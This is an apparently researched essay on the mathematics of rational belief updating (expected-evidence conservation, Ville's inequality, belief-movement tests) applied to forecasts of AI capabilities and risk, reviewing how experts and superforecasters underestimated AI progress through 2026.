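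The theorem also counts against a sceptic who doubts a claim but expects the evidence to persuade them. They think the claim is probably false, and if it is, the evidence will on average make them doubt it more.

A believer, however, can coherently predict that sceptics will come round. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2020), in *Information Validates the Prior*, prove that when two people disagree about whether something is true but agree on how reliable the evidence is, each should expect shared evidence to move the other towards their own view. Suppose a sceptic at 0.2 and a believer at 0.8 both await the circuit test. A pass would take the believer to 0.97 and a failure to 0.31. The sceptic thinks a pass has a 26% chance, and so expects the believer to end up at 0.48 on average. The believer thinks a pass has a 74% chance, and expects the sceptic to end up at 0.52 on average. Both therefore expect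 the gap between them to shrink from 0.60 to 0.28.

### Carlsmith on foreseen progress

Carlsmith's own examples concern catastrophe. He writes of "doom", by which he means an existential catastrophe caused by AI systems whose goals conflict with ours. He was writing soon after GPT-4 came out, and he imagines someone who is 80% sure that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". If it is, they will give doom a probability of 50%, and if it isn't, 10%. Their probability today should therefore be

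0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42.

But GPT-6 is still far away, and the thought of it doesn't frighten them much. When they try to imagine a scary-smart GPT-6, they guess that they would put doom at only 20%. This gives

0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.18.

Then GPT-6 arrives and is as clever as they expected. Seeing it frightens them much more than expecting it did, and they raise their estimate of the risk to 50%. They had been 80% sure that this would happen, so they could have made most of that increase in advance.

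The mistake lets someone make money from them. While their probability of doom is 18%, they will agree to sell a ticket for $30 if GPT-6 turns out to be scary smart. The ticket pays $100 in the event of doom. (Carlsmith sets aside the problem of collecting the payout after doom.) They expect to value the ticket at $20 by then, so the sale looks like a $10 profit. But if GPT-6 does turn out to be scary smart, they will value the ticket at $50 and have to sell it for $30.

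Carlsmith thinks he made this mistake himself. In a 2021 report he put the probability of doom by 2070 at 5%, and the probability that sufficiently advanced AI agents would exist by then at 65%. Dividing 5 by 65 gives about 8%, which implied that if he faced machines that surpassed people at science, strategy and persuasion, he would be about 92% confident of avoiding doom. On reflection he expected to be far more scared than that, and he soon more than doubled his 5% estimate.

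He blames the gap on gut feelings, which respond to what people see and very little to what they only predict. In April 2023 he read a paper about a simulated town where 25 AI characters organized a Valentine's Day party. It made him feel more inclined to believe that he himself was living in a simulation, even though a year earlier he would have thought it very likely that someone would build such a thing, and a friend had told him as much.

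Carlsmith accepts that later feelings can mislead, as when someone with a phobia of flying boards a plane. He trusts his future self on AI because that self will know more, and he accepts that this holds whether he becomes more worried or less. The possibility that he might meet an advanced system and find it less alarming than he had feared should therefore lower his present estimate of the risk.

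The same arithmetic applies to a capability claim. Suppose an accountant gives a credence of 0.1 to the claim that, by the end of 2030, an AI system will be able to prepare a mid-sized company's annual accounts without help. The accountant also thinks there is a 70% chance that next year's models will keep a small shop's books for a month without an error. They would raise their credence in the claim to 0.5 if they saw this happen, and lower it to 0.05 otherwise. Their credence today should then be 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.05, or about 0.37. They can keep 0.1 only if a flawless month would leave them at 0.14 or below, since 0.7 × 0.14 is about 0.1. Many sceptics would probably find it easier to state the 0.1 than to commit to going no higher than 0.14 after a flawless month.

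One way to catch the mistake is to write down the expected results and the response to each. *Some of my predictable updates on AI*, a follow-up to Carlsmith's essay, did this before Google released Gemini. It predicted that Gemini would be about as good as GPT-4. A substantially better model would justify slightly more confidence that powerful AI would come soon, and a substantially worse one slightly less. It also raised the concern that committing to responses in advance might make it harder to react properly if a result came about in an unforeseen way.

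### The waterfall

Sometimes a person can coherently expect to become more confident of something they think unlikely. Carlsmith takes his main example from the researcher Katja Grace. You are in a boat on a river, and you think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there isn't one, a sign a mile down the river will say so. If there is one, you think there is a 10% chance it is big enough to kill you. Your credence that you will die is 0.8 × 0.1, or 8%. You think there is an 80% chance that you will pass the one-mile point without seeing a sign, which would raise your credence to 10%. So you expect to become more worried about dying, but the 20% chance of seeing the sign and dropping to zero keeps the average of your possible future credences, weighted by their probabilities, at 8%.

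Grace's other example is a car journey planned for three o'clock, which has a 10% chance of falling through. As three o'clock approaches and nobody cancels, the probability of an accident today gradually rises. Once the drive begins, the probability falls because less and less of the journey remains.

A sceptic about AI's abilities can be in the same position. Suppose a company is training a model much larger than any before it. A sceptic thinks there is an 80% chance that the company will finish and, if it does, a 10% chance that the model will be able to do a junior lawyer's whole job. They now give the claim that the model will have this ability a probability of 8%, and they expect to raise it to 10% after the launch. Tests will then probably bring it down towards zero. The sceptic can, without contradiction, expect to take the claim more seriously next year and still expect it to turn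 out false.

The excuse covers only small changes, such as a rise from 8% to 10%. Somebody who jumps to 50% after passing the one-mile point has either learned something surprising about the waterfall or misjudged it before. The excuse also requires that nobody can hear how big the waterfall is until they are close. Carlsmith thinks some dangers from AI may be like that, because things could look fine until just before they go wrong. Evidence about capabilities usually comes earlier. Developers can test smaller models on parts of a lawyer's job before the large one exists, and a sceptic who expects the smaller models to do badly should expect their credence to fall before the launch.

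### The largest rise a person can expect

A person should think there is at most a 1/x chance that their credence in any claim will ever grow x-fold. For example, they should think their credence is at most 50% likely to double and at most 10% likely to grow tenfold.

Let c be the present credence, and let p be the chance that the credence on a single later date will be at least xc. Credences are never negative, so the expected future credence is at least p × xc. The expected future credence equals c, so p × xc is at most c, and p is at most 1/x. This is Markov's inequality.

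The limit stays the same even if a person checks their credence every day for ten years, which gives them many more chances to catch it at a high point. The mathematician Jean Ville proved this in 1939. *Randomized and Exchangeable Improvements of Markov's, Chebyshev's and Chernoff's Inequalities* (2023) proves it by applying Markov's inequality to a process that stops early. Suppose the person stops taking in evidence as soon as their credence reaches xc. Each step they skip had an expected change of zero, so their expected final credence is still c. If their credence ever reaches xc, it will now also be at least xc at the end. Markov's inequality for the final date therefore covers every earlier date, however long the period.

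According to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), Ville described a gambler who starts with one unit of money and keeps betting to try to win the casino's entire capital. If the games are fair and the casino has 1,000 units, the gambler has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding.

The table gives the largest chance that a person can coherently allow of their credence ever reaching a given level.

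| Credence now | Ever reaching 0.1 | Ever reaching 0.5 | Ever reaching 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0001 | 0.1% | 0.02% | 0.01% |
| 0.01 | 10% | 2% | 1.1% |
| 0.05 | 50% | 10% | 5.6% |
| 0.2 | already above | 40% | 22% |

The example of the boat on the river is exactly at the limit. A rise from 8% to 10% is a factor of 1.25, and 1/1.25 is 80%, so nobody on the boat could be 80% sure of a larger rise.

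The same rule, applied to the claim's negation, limits how sure someone can be that their credence will fall to a given level. If a sceptic's credence falls from 0.2 to 0.1, their credence in the negation rises from 0.8 to 0.9. A sceptic at 0.2 can therefore be at most 0.8/0.9, or about 89%, sure that their credence will halve at some point, but at most 50% sure that it will double.

The limits also mean that people shouldn't expect their probabilities to go back and forth for long. A person at 0.2 should expect at most a 2/3 chance of rising to 0.3, and from there at most a 7/8 chance of returning to 0.2. The chance of making that round trip ten times is at most (2/3 × 7/8)¹⁰, or about half a percent. Yet people who follow AI often swing like this. Carlsmith describes days when he can't see how things could go well and days when he can hardly remember the argument for worrying. Grace suggested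 to him that people can hold only part of the evidence in mind at once, so the number they give depends on which part they are thinking about.

Ville's inequality also limits the chance that evidence will badly mislead someone. If a claim is true, the chance that evidence will ever cut someone's current odds on it by a factor of x or more is at most 1/x, provided that they have the likelihoods right. For example, if someone gives a true claim a probability of 0.2, or odds of 1 to 4, there is at most a 1% chance that their odds will ever fall to 1 to 400. If a sceptic's odds on AI being able to do something fell that far, and AI then turned out to be able to do it, the sceptic would have good reason to suspect that they had misjudged the tests.

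### Very small probabilities

The limit matters most for people who give very low numbers. Carlsmith's example is the philosopher David Thorstad, who once put the probability of doom at 0.00002%, or 1 in 5 million. Someone with that credence can allow at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of ever reaching 0.2%, and at most 1 in 50,000 of ever reaching 1%. Suppose they also thought it more likely than not that GPT-6 would be as impressive as it turned out to be. Then seeing it should at most have doubled their credence, to 0.00004%. If they felt even a slight twinge of real worry, they had probably not believed the original number. (Thorstad later called his figure too generous, and doubts that estimating AI risk makes methodological sense at all.)

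Other people give a low probability of doom and name the evidence they are waiting for. Carlsmith imagines someone who will stay below 1 in 1,000 until a journal like *Nature* publishes the argument for doom. If they think there is a 10% chance of such a paper, and it would raise their estimate above 1%, that possibility alone should already put their estimate above 1 in 1,000.

People also give tiny probabilities to capability claims. In the forum thread *quick polls on ai timelines*, one commenter puts the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2035, on their own demanding definition, at much less than 1 in 10,000. Even at 1 in 10,000, they could allow at most a 1% chance of their credence rising to 1% before then. If they had also given AI a 1 in 20 chance of soon helping to prove the Riemann hypothesis, such a proof could have multiplied their credence by at most 20, to 0.2%.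 Likewise, someone who gives AGI by 2035 a probability of 99.99% can allow at most a 1% chance of ever dropping to 99%.

Carlsmith warns against using this as a trap. He imagines a questioner who demands the probability that the next president will be a potato. The other person says 1 in 10⁵⁰, thinks again and says 1 in 10⁴⁰. The questioner points out that the number has grown ten-billion-fold without evidence to justify the change. But the person never had a worked-out set of probabilities for potatoes, only a sense that it won't happen, which both numbers expressed clumsily. Someone who says "one in a million" about an AI capability may mean no more than that. It seems fairer to ask them how likely they think a particular result is, and what they would think after seeing it, than to treat their number as exact.

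The limit also gives no one a reason to hold back once the evidence is in. Carlsmith thinks that someone who said 0.00002% and now feels that 20% is about right should consider that the earlier number was far too low, rather than settle on something below 20% because their earlier self was so sure they would never get there. He says the same of his own estimate of 5%. By the 1/x limit, he should have thought it less than 50% likely that this estimate would double, and it soon did. He is not sure whether he had received enough new evidence to justify the change, and prefers to say "oops" and move on.

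### Forecasts of dates

People often state their views on AI as a date, and these dates can move in ways that look irrational but aren't. Suppose a forecaster thinks that a capability has a 10% chance of arriving each year, whatever has happened before. The average wait is then ten years, so the expected date is year 10. There is a 90% chance that the capability hasn't arrived by the end of year 1, in which case the average wait is still ten years and the expected date becomes year 11. There is a 10% chance that it has arrived, in which case the date is year 1, nine years earlier than expected.

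| The forecaster's figure | Now | After year 1, if it arrives (10%) | After year 1, if it doesn't (90%) | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected date | year 10 | year 1 | year 11 | year 10 |
| Credence in arrival by year 5 | 0.41 | 1 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| Median date | year 7 | year 1 | year 8 | year 7.3 |

The expected date is a martingale, but in any given year it will probably move later. This forecaster has a 35% chance of going ten years without an arrival and saying "ten years away" every time. Repeating that forecast would not be a mistake, even though people make fun of predictions that stay the same distance in the future.

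A forecaster who is unsure of the yearly chance should expect bigger delays, because a year without an arrival also suggests the chance is low. Suppose they think the chance is equally likely to be 20% or 5%. Their expected date is year 12.5, and if nothing arrives in year 1, it moves back by about 1.6 years. So if a forecaster's expected date moves earlier while the capability still hasn't arrived, they must have seen more progress than they expected.

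*What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?* points out that the expected date is undefined for anyone who gives some probability to the capability never arriving. They could average only over the cases in which it does arrive, but that average isn't a martingale. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that the capability will never arrive, and otherwise a 10% chance each year that it will. Their average is year 10. There is a 5% chance that it will arrive in year 1, which would make the average year 1, and a 95% chance that it won't, which would make the average year 11. The expected figure after one year is 10.5, so they can foresee it moving half a year later on average.

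The other alternative is the median, the date by which the forecaster thinks arrival is at least as likely as not. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* traces the views of two AI Futures Project forecasters back to 2018, using medians because they had the most past data. The table shows that a median can drift too. The drift can be much larger than 0.3 years. For example, if someone gives a 60% chance to a capability arriving in 2030 and a 40% chance to 2050, their median today is 2030. If they will learn tomorrow which date is right, tomorrow's median will be either 2030 or 2050, and the average weighted by those chances is 2038. With the two chances swapped, today's median would be 2050 and tomorrow's average 2042.

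This happens because a median depends only on where the halfway point falls, not on how far away the dates on either side are. But when the forecaster learns the answer, those distances affect how far the median moves. A forecaster can therefore expect their median date to move years in one direction without breaking any rule. But they can never expect their credence that the capability will arrive by a fixed date, such as the end of 2030, to change on average, even though it may fall in most years as the deadline approaches.

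## Whether forecasters of AI progress have updated rationally

We can test whether a forecaster changes their mind too much by looking only at their probabilities, without seeing the evidence behind them. New evidence should on average make a rational person more certain, so someone whose credence keeps moving a long way without settling is probably making a mistake. Augenblick and Rabin (2019) built a statistical test on this idea in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*.

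### Comparing movement with uncertainty

The test compares how much a person's credence moves with how much their uncertainty falls. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in the credence. If a credence goes from 0.2 to 0.5 and then to 0.4, the movement is 0.09 + 0.01, or 0.10. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), where p is the credence. It is highest, at 0.25, when p is 0.5, and zero when p is 0 or 1. Augenblick and Rabin prove that over any period a Bayesian's expected movement equals the expected fall in their uncertainty.

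In their example, someone watches two tosses of a fair coin and keeps track of their credence that both will land heads.

| Tosses | Credence in two heads | Movement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Heads, heads | 1/4, then 1/2, then 1 | 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16 |
| Heads, tails | 1/4, then 1/2, then 0 | 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16 |
| Tails, heads | 1/4, then 0, then 0 | 1/16 |
| Tails, tails | 1/4, then 0, then 0 | 1/16 |

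The four outcomes are equally likely, so the expected movement is 3/16. The uncertainty starts at 1/4 × 3/4, which is also 3/16, and always ends at zero.

The proof takes one line of algebra. If p is the present credence and q is the next one, then

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q).

The left side is the movement in one step minus the fall in uncertainty. The person already knows p, and the expected value of q is p, so the expected value of the right side is zero. Adding up the steps gives the theorem for any period.

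The right side is positive whenever a credence above 0.5 falls or a credence below 0.5 rises, so the test detects credences that tend to move back towards 0.5. People who overreact to news have credences like this, as do people who forget what they knew before the news arrived. People who underreact show too little movement for the certainty they gain.

The movement test is poor at detecting a slow drift in one direction. Suppose a sceptic's credence in some capability claim rises from 0.1 to 0.9 in eight equal steps. The movement is only 0.08, and with 80 equal steps it would be 0.008. Uncertainty is 0.09 at both ends, so the reduction in uncertainty is zero, which is close to the movement. Yet if the sceptic could have foreseen each step, they broke the rule every time. Augenblick and Rabin simulated people who start with a credence of 0.6 when it should be 0.5 and then update correctly.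 With 100 records, the movement test flagged the error 6% of the time, about as often as it would flag a perfect Bayesian. A plain check for whether credences drift on average flagged it 52% of the time. The plain check is therefore more useful for AI forecasts, where the usual complaint is that people keep being wrong in the same direction.

Augenblick and Rabin applied their test to 3,408 volunteers who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The volunteers' credences moved about 20% more than the fall in their uncertainty justified. The same people's credences tended to move too much in both halves of a year, so this looks like a personal habit. Prices on Betfair, a betting exchange, moved only 4.6% too much across some 286,000 sporting events, and 1.2% too much when Augenblick and Rabin excluded very small bets. Live odds for baseball games, produced by an algorithm, moved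 about 7% too little.

### Forecast dates are much harder to test

Most people state their views on AI as a date. Augenblick and Rabin show that any sequence of expected values, however erratic, could be very likely for some perfectly rational person, so erratic changes in a forecaster's expected date can't alone show that the forecaster is irrational. Credences must stay between 0 and 1, which limits how far they can swing, but an expected date has no such limits.

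Suppose a forecaster's expected date for some capability is 2050. Each year they see a 95% chance that progress will continue, which would bring the date forward by 2 years, and a 5% chance that it will stall, which would push the date back by 38 years. These balance, so the forecaster expects no change on average. But there is a 77% chance that the date will move earlier five years in a row, to 2040. Someone who saw only the dates could conclude that the forecaster kept updating too slowly and failed to learn from it.

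To test such a record, an observer also needs to know how uncertain the forecaster was. Augenblick and Rabin show that the expected squared movement in an expected value equals the expected fall in its variance. If a forecaster says "2060, with a standard deviation of 10 years", the variance is 100, so their squared movements should add up to about 100 on average by the time the question is settled. If the expected date then goes to 2045 and on to 2032, the total is already 225 + 169, or 394. A rational forecaster would have had at most about a one in four chance of moving that much. That is suggestive, but hardly damning. Many public forecasts of AI give a single year and no range, and nobody can run even this weak test on them. (Medians add the further problem that they can drift without any error.)

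### Weak and strong evidence

*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2024) finds that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence.

In the main experiment, 500 participants saw one card from either a green deck, which held more spades than diamonds, or a purple deck, which held more diamonds than spades. They then estimated the probability that the card came from each deck. Almost everyone updated in the right direction, but they adjusted too little for how lopsided the decks were, treating very weak evidence as if it were twice as strong as it was and giving strong evidence too little weight. The proposed explanation is that people usually know which direction to update in but have only a rough idea of how far, so they update by an intermediate amount.

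The same pattern appeared when basketball fans estimated a team's chances after each basket. They overreacted to baskets in the first quarter, which are weak evidence of who will win, and underreacted to those in the fourth. Betting markets and options on the S&P 500 share index also moved too much when the outcome was far off. In the options market, the overreaction stopped, and sometimes reversed, in the last two weeks before expiry.

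In a 2023 version of the paper, Augenblick and colleagues fitted a curve to the card results:

perceived strength = 0.88 × (true strength)^0.76,

where strength is the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio. The two are equal at a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. Below that people overreact, and above it they underreact. If people treated news about AI as they treated the cards, they would respond to a minor product launch with a ratio of 1.1 as if it were about 1.16, and to a major result with a ratio of 50 as if it were about 12. Somebody who began with a credence of 0.2 would then reach 0.75 after the major result, when they ought to reach 0.93. The participants also made too little of the number of signals when they saw several, which could matter for AI, where much of the evidence arrives as a long series of modest improvements.

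That is an extrapolation from a card game, but it suggests that a person could follow AI closely, change their mind every week, and still have views that lag behind the evidence.

### Forecasts that were too slow

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament with 169 participants. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes them as a mix of subject experts and superforecasters, who have proven records of accurate prediction. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had been settled. One was about when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI reached that standard in July 2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to this result and to the scores AI reached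 on three benchmarks.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

The participants were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram by 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as was actually captured.

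AI researchers did no better on mathematics. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Their median estimate for when AI would solve a famous unsolved problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. AI produced a computer-checked solution to one in September 2026. Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few who predicted this. Schmidt made his forecast in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

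In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute also started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, which surveys the same people repeatedly. The panel has more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters, according to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, and the surveys also include members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Karger, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. Spread evenly over the 15 years from 2026 to 2040, that is a 4% chance for each year. The solution in 2026 was therefore a surprise, but the panel had allowed for it.

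Todd joined LEAP in August 2025. One of its questions concerned FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check. Todd forecast that AI would score 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was more optimistic than most of the panel. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, he forecast 23% by the end of 2026, again well above the average. The best score was already 53% at the end of 2025.

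Other LEAP questions used the "time horizon" devised by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, when the record was 1.5 hours at 80% success. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model.

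The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) describes a similar experience in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. On 14 January she forecast the longest time horizon, at 50% success, that any model would reach by the end of 2026. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. The record was then about five hours, and the long-run trend implied slightly under 20 hours by the end of the year. She set her median a few hours above the trend because progress might have sped up.

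In February METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours. The estimate was very rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR was running out of tasks hard enough to tell the best models apart. But the model had succeeded at least once on 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours. By 5 March Cotra no longer thought it plausible that AI agents would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks in December, and she now guessed that their time horizon would be more than 100 hours by then.

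### Forecasts that were too fast or about right

"Almost everyone was too slow" fairly summarises the forecasts that Todd reviews, but not every survey. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 people who answered a survey around the start of 2025. Most had heard of it through an AI newsletter or social media. They were unusually optimistic about the speed of AI progress, and half of them expected machines to be better and cheaper than people at every task by 2030.

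| Measure | When asked | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath | 2%, soon 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55%, soon 72% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
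| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The survey's respondents were almost exactly right on two benchmarks, too high on one and too low on the other two. They badly underestimated revenue and overestimated public concern. Their success on FrontierMath makes Todd's error look more avoidable. Their median forecast was 40% for the end of 2025, made months before Todd predicted 32% for the end of 2026.

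The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, predicted faster progress than has occurred. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that the quantities they had forecast were changing at about 65% of the predicted pace, and in July they raised this estimate to about 75%. They had expected a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best was 74.5%. Revenue, however, grew slightly faster than in the scenario. Todd points out that the scenario described the single course of events its authors considered most likely, which was faster than their median forecast.

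Some well-known individual forecasts failed outright. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an unsigned website that tracks what it considers the loudest predictions, had settled five by September 2026 and counted four as misses:

- Geoffrey Hinton's forecast that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021;
- Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by 2025;
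- Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025;
- Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

The only successful forecast was of Olympiad gold. Todd judges the heads of AI companies less harshly, and thinks that anyone who took their "in six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done well. He would accept a forecast that comes true a year late, which the website counts as a miss. The forecast about radiologists fails by both standards.

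Forecasts about the wider economy held up best. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. The same people could greatly underestimate how quickly AI capabilities would improve and still be right about the economy, so a general reluctance to predict change doesn't explain their mistakes.

### Whether being too slow was irrational

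It is tempting to conclude that forecasters who were so often too slow must have been irrational. But a rational person who gives something a 10% chance should see it happen 10% of the time, and the many misses weren't independent of one another. Forecasters read the same news, and a better way of training models tends to raise scores on many benchmarks at once. One surprise can make hundreds of people wrong about dozens of questions. (Augenblick and Rabin adjust their statistics for this reason, since shared news moves many people's credences together.)

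In the 2022 tournament, how badly the forecasters did depends on whether the four AI results in the table were independent. If they were, the superforecasters' probabilities imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' imply 1 in 500. But all four might depend on whether language models improved quickly. In that case the chance of all four could be as high as the chance of the least likely one, which is 2.3% for superforecasters and 8.6% for experts. An event with an 8.6% chance is unlikely, but its happening doesn't prove that the experts reasoned badly. The superforecasters look worse than the experts on either assumption.

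Todd's explanation of his own early forecasts fits this too. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether a recent speed-up would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the faster trend and the older, slower one. For example, a model time horizon of 5 hours will grow to about 16 hours in a year if it doubles every seven months, and to 40 if it doubles every four. Someone who thinks the two trends equally likely might reasonably forecast 26 hours, which is midway between them in doublings. Everyone who reasons this way will predict too little progress on every question the trend affects if the speed-up lasts, and too much if it fades.

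The fact that most forecasters predicted slower progress than occurred should, by itself, change an observer's mind only moderately. Suppose the observer initially thinks there is a 30% chance that forecasters are biased against fast progress. The observer also thinks there was a 90% chance that nearly all of them would predict too slow a pace if they were biased, and a 40% chance if they were rational but shared the same information. The likelihood ratio is 2.25, which raises the observer's probability of bias to 49%. Adding another 200 forecasters who read the same news would hardly raise it further.

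Repeated misses by the same people are better evidence. Someone who gives an honest median thinks the result is equally likely to fall above or below it. Once they learn the result, they should adjust their median so that the next result is again equally likely to fall on either side. If they make each forecast after seeing the previous result, the chance of five results in a row beating their median is 1 in 32. A person who underreacts to strong evidence would easily produce such a run, because each correction would leave their median too low.

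The record contains a few short runs of this kind. Superforecasters as a group underestimated progress on benchmarks in 2022 and again on the LEAP questions of 2025, when actual progress nearly passed their forecast for the end of 2026 while the survey was still open. Revenue forecasts were also too low. The 421 people in the 2025 survey guessed about half the true figure. Superforecasters later predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would together earn $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July. But two or three misses in a row aren't rare, and these groups weren't exactly the same people.

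Cotra concedes in her title that she had made the same mistake before. A bell-shaped curve (on a logarithmic scale) through her January percentiles gives about a 1% chance of a time horizon above 100 hours by December. Seven weeks later she thought this more likely than not. A rational forecaster's credence has at most a 1/x chance of ever growing x-fold, so she should have given such a change of mind at most a 2% chance. To justify the change, the evidence would have needed a likelihood ratio of about 100, and a single measurement that could have meant anything from 5 to 66 hours is too weak for that. She also cited AI agents that had written a web browser and a C compiler, which is further evidence, but her January range was probably still too narrow. She made this mistake despite being one of the better forecasters, having come third of the 421 in the 2025 survey.

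She deserves credit for revising quickly, and so does Todd. He found that in his early forecasts he had given too little weight to the faster trend and misread how benchmark scores grow. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a jump from 2% to 4% is the same size as one from 10% to 20%, not one from 10% to 12%. He says he had corrected both errors by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts then became more accurate.

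Some forecasters also seem to have neglected information they already had, which is harder to excuse than bad luck. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. This is partly because many questions concerned things that change slowly, so the result is weaker evidence about AI than it seems.

LEAP's time-horizon answers give a more direct example. The median expert expected the record time horizon at 80% success to rise from 1.5 hours in April 2026 to 3.4 hours by December, about 1.2 doublings in eight months. Reaching 8 hours would take roughly another 1.2 doublings, yet the median expert gave only even odds of that happening by 2030. Someone could believe both if they expected progress to slow sharply in 2027, and the two medians may come from different people. But a panellist who gave both answers without expecting a slowdown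 could have found the conflict from the arithmetic alone, without waiting for a new model.

LEAP has begun to show how the same people change their minds. In mid-2025 it asked how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a scale where credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. It asked again nine months later. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Over those nine months, about 15% of participants moved up by more than one level, while 11% moved down by more than one. The averages are expected values, so the negative result applies, and we can't tell from them alone whether the rise was too small, too large or about right. Repeated credences in a claim with a fixed date would be much easier to judge.

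### Whether near-term accuracy predicts long-run views

So far, people who were right about recent AI progress don't agree about what comes next. If they did, everyone else would have a good reason to listen to them. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the 2022 participants' accuracy on the settled questions with their estimates of various risks to humanity by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. However, the settled questions covered energy and weapons as well as AI, so a high score didn't necessarily show good judgement about AI.

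Epoch AI made a more relevant comparison, between people in the 2025 survey who expected machines to surpass humans at every task by 2030 and people who expected it later. The first group made bolder benchmark forecasts, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Those with later dates did very slightly better, a difference that could easily have been due to chance.

Forecasters can agree about benchmark results and still disagree about what they imply. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that human-level AI is decades away. Much of their disagreement is about how far good benchmark scores show that AI is close to doing everything people can do. No benchmark result will settle that question, even if both of them predict the result accurately.

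Skill at predicting technology may also not carry over to predicting society. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) finds that the technical forecasts in Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario *What 2026 Looks Like* held up, including the development of chatbots into agents, while most of its political, geopolitical and cultural forecasts did not. Nardo argues that AI's future increasingly depends on the areas where such forecasters have done worst.

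In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) thinks the record on capabilities favours those who expected fast progress over many of their critics. He still doubts these forecasters' claims about how quickly superintelligence will arrive and how completely it will transform the world. His position is consistent, because the record gives a sceptic good reason to trust the forecasters more about next year's benchmarks but less reason to accept their view of 2040.

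A stronger test is due in 2030, when more of the 2022 questions will be settled. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he has, the experts will have given the outcome nine times the probability the superforecasters did. If he hasn't, the superforecasters will have given it only 1.09 times the probability the experts did, and the two groups' accuracy will be almost as hard to tell apart as it is now.

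## How much a reported AI success should count

Judging forecasters by benchmark scores assumes that the scores are sound. Most people learn what AI systems can do from reports, often written by the company that built the system. How much a report should raise someone's credence that a system has an ability depends on how likely they would have been to see the same report if the system lacked that ability.

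Suppose a person has a credence of 0.2 that a new model can find the mistakes in a commercial contract without help. The developer then announces that it can. The person thinks this announcement had a 90% chance of being made if the model has the ability and 60% if it doesn't, because the developer wants customers and could probably find some contracts on which the model does well. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so the person's credence rises only to 0.27.

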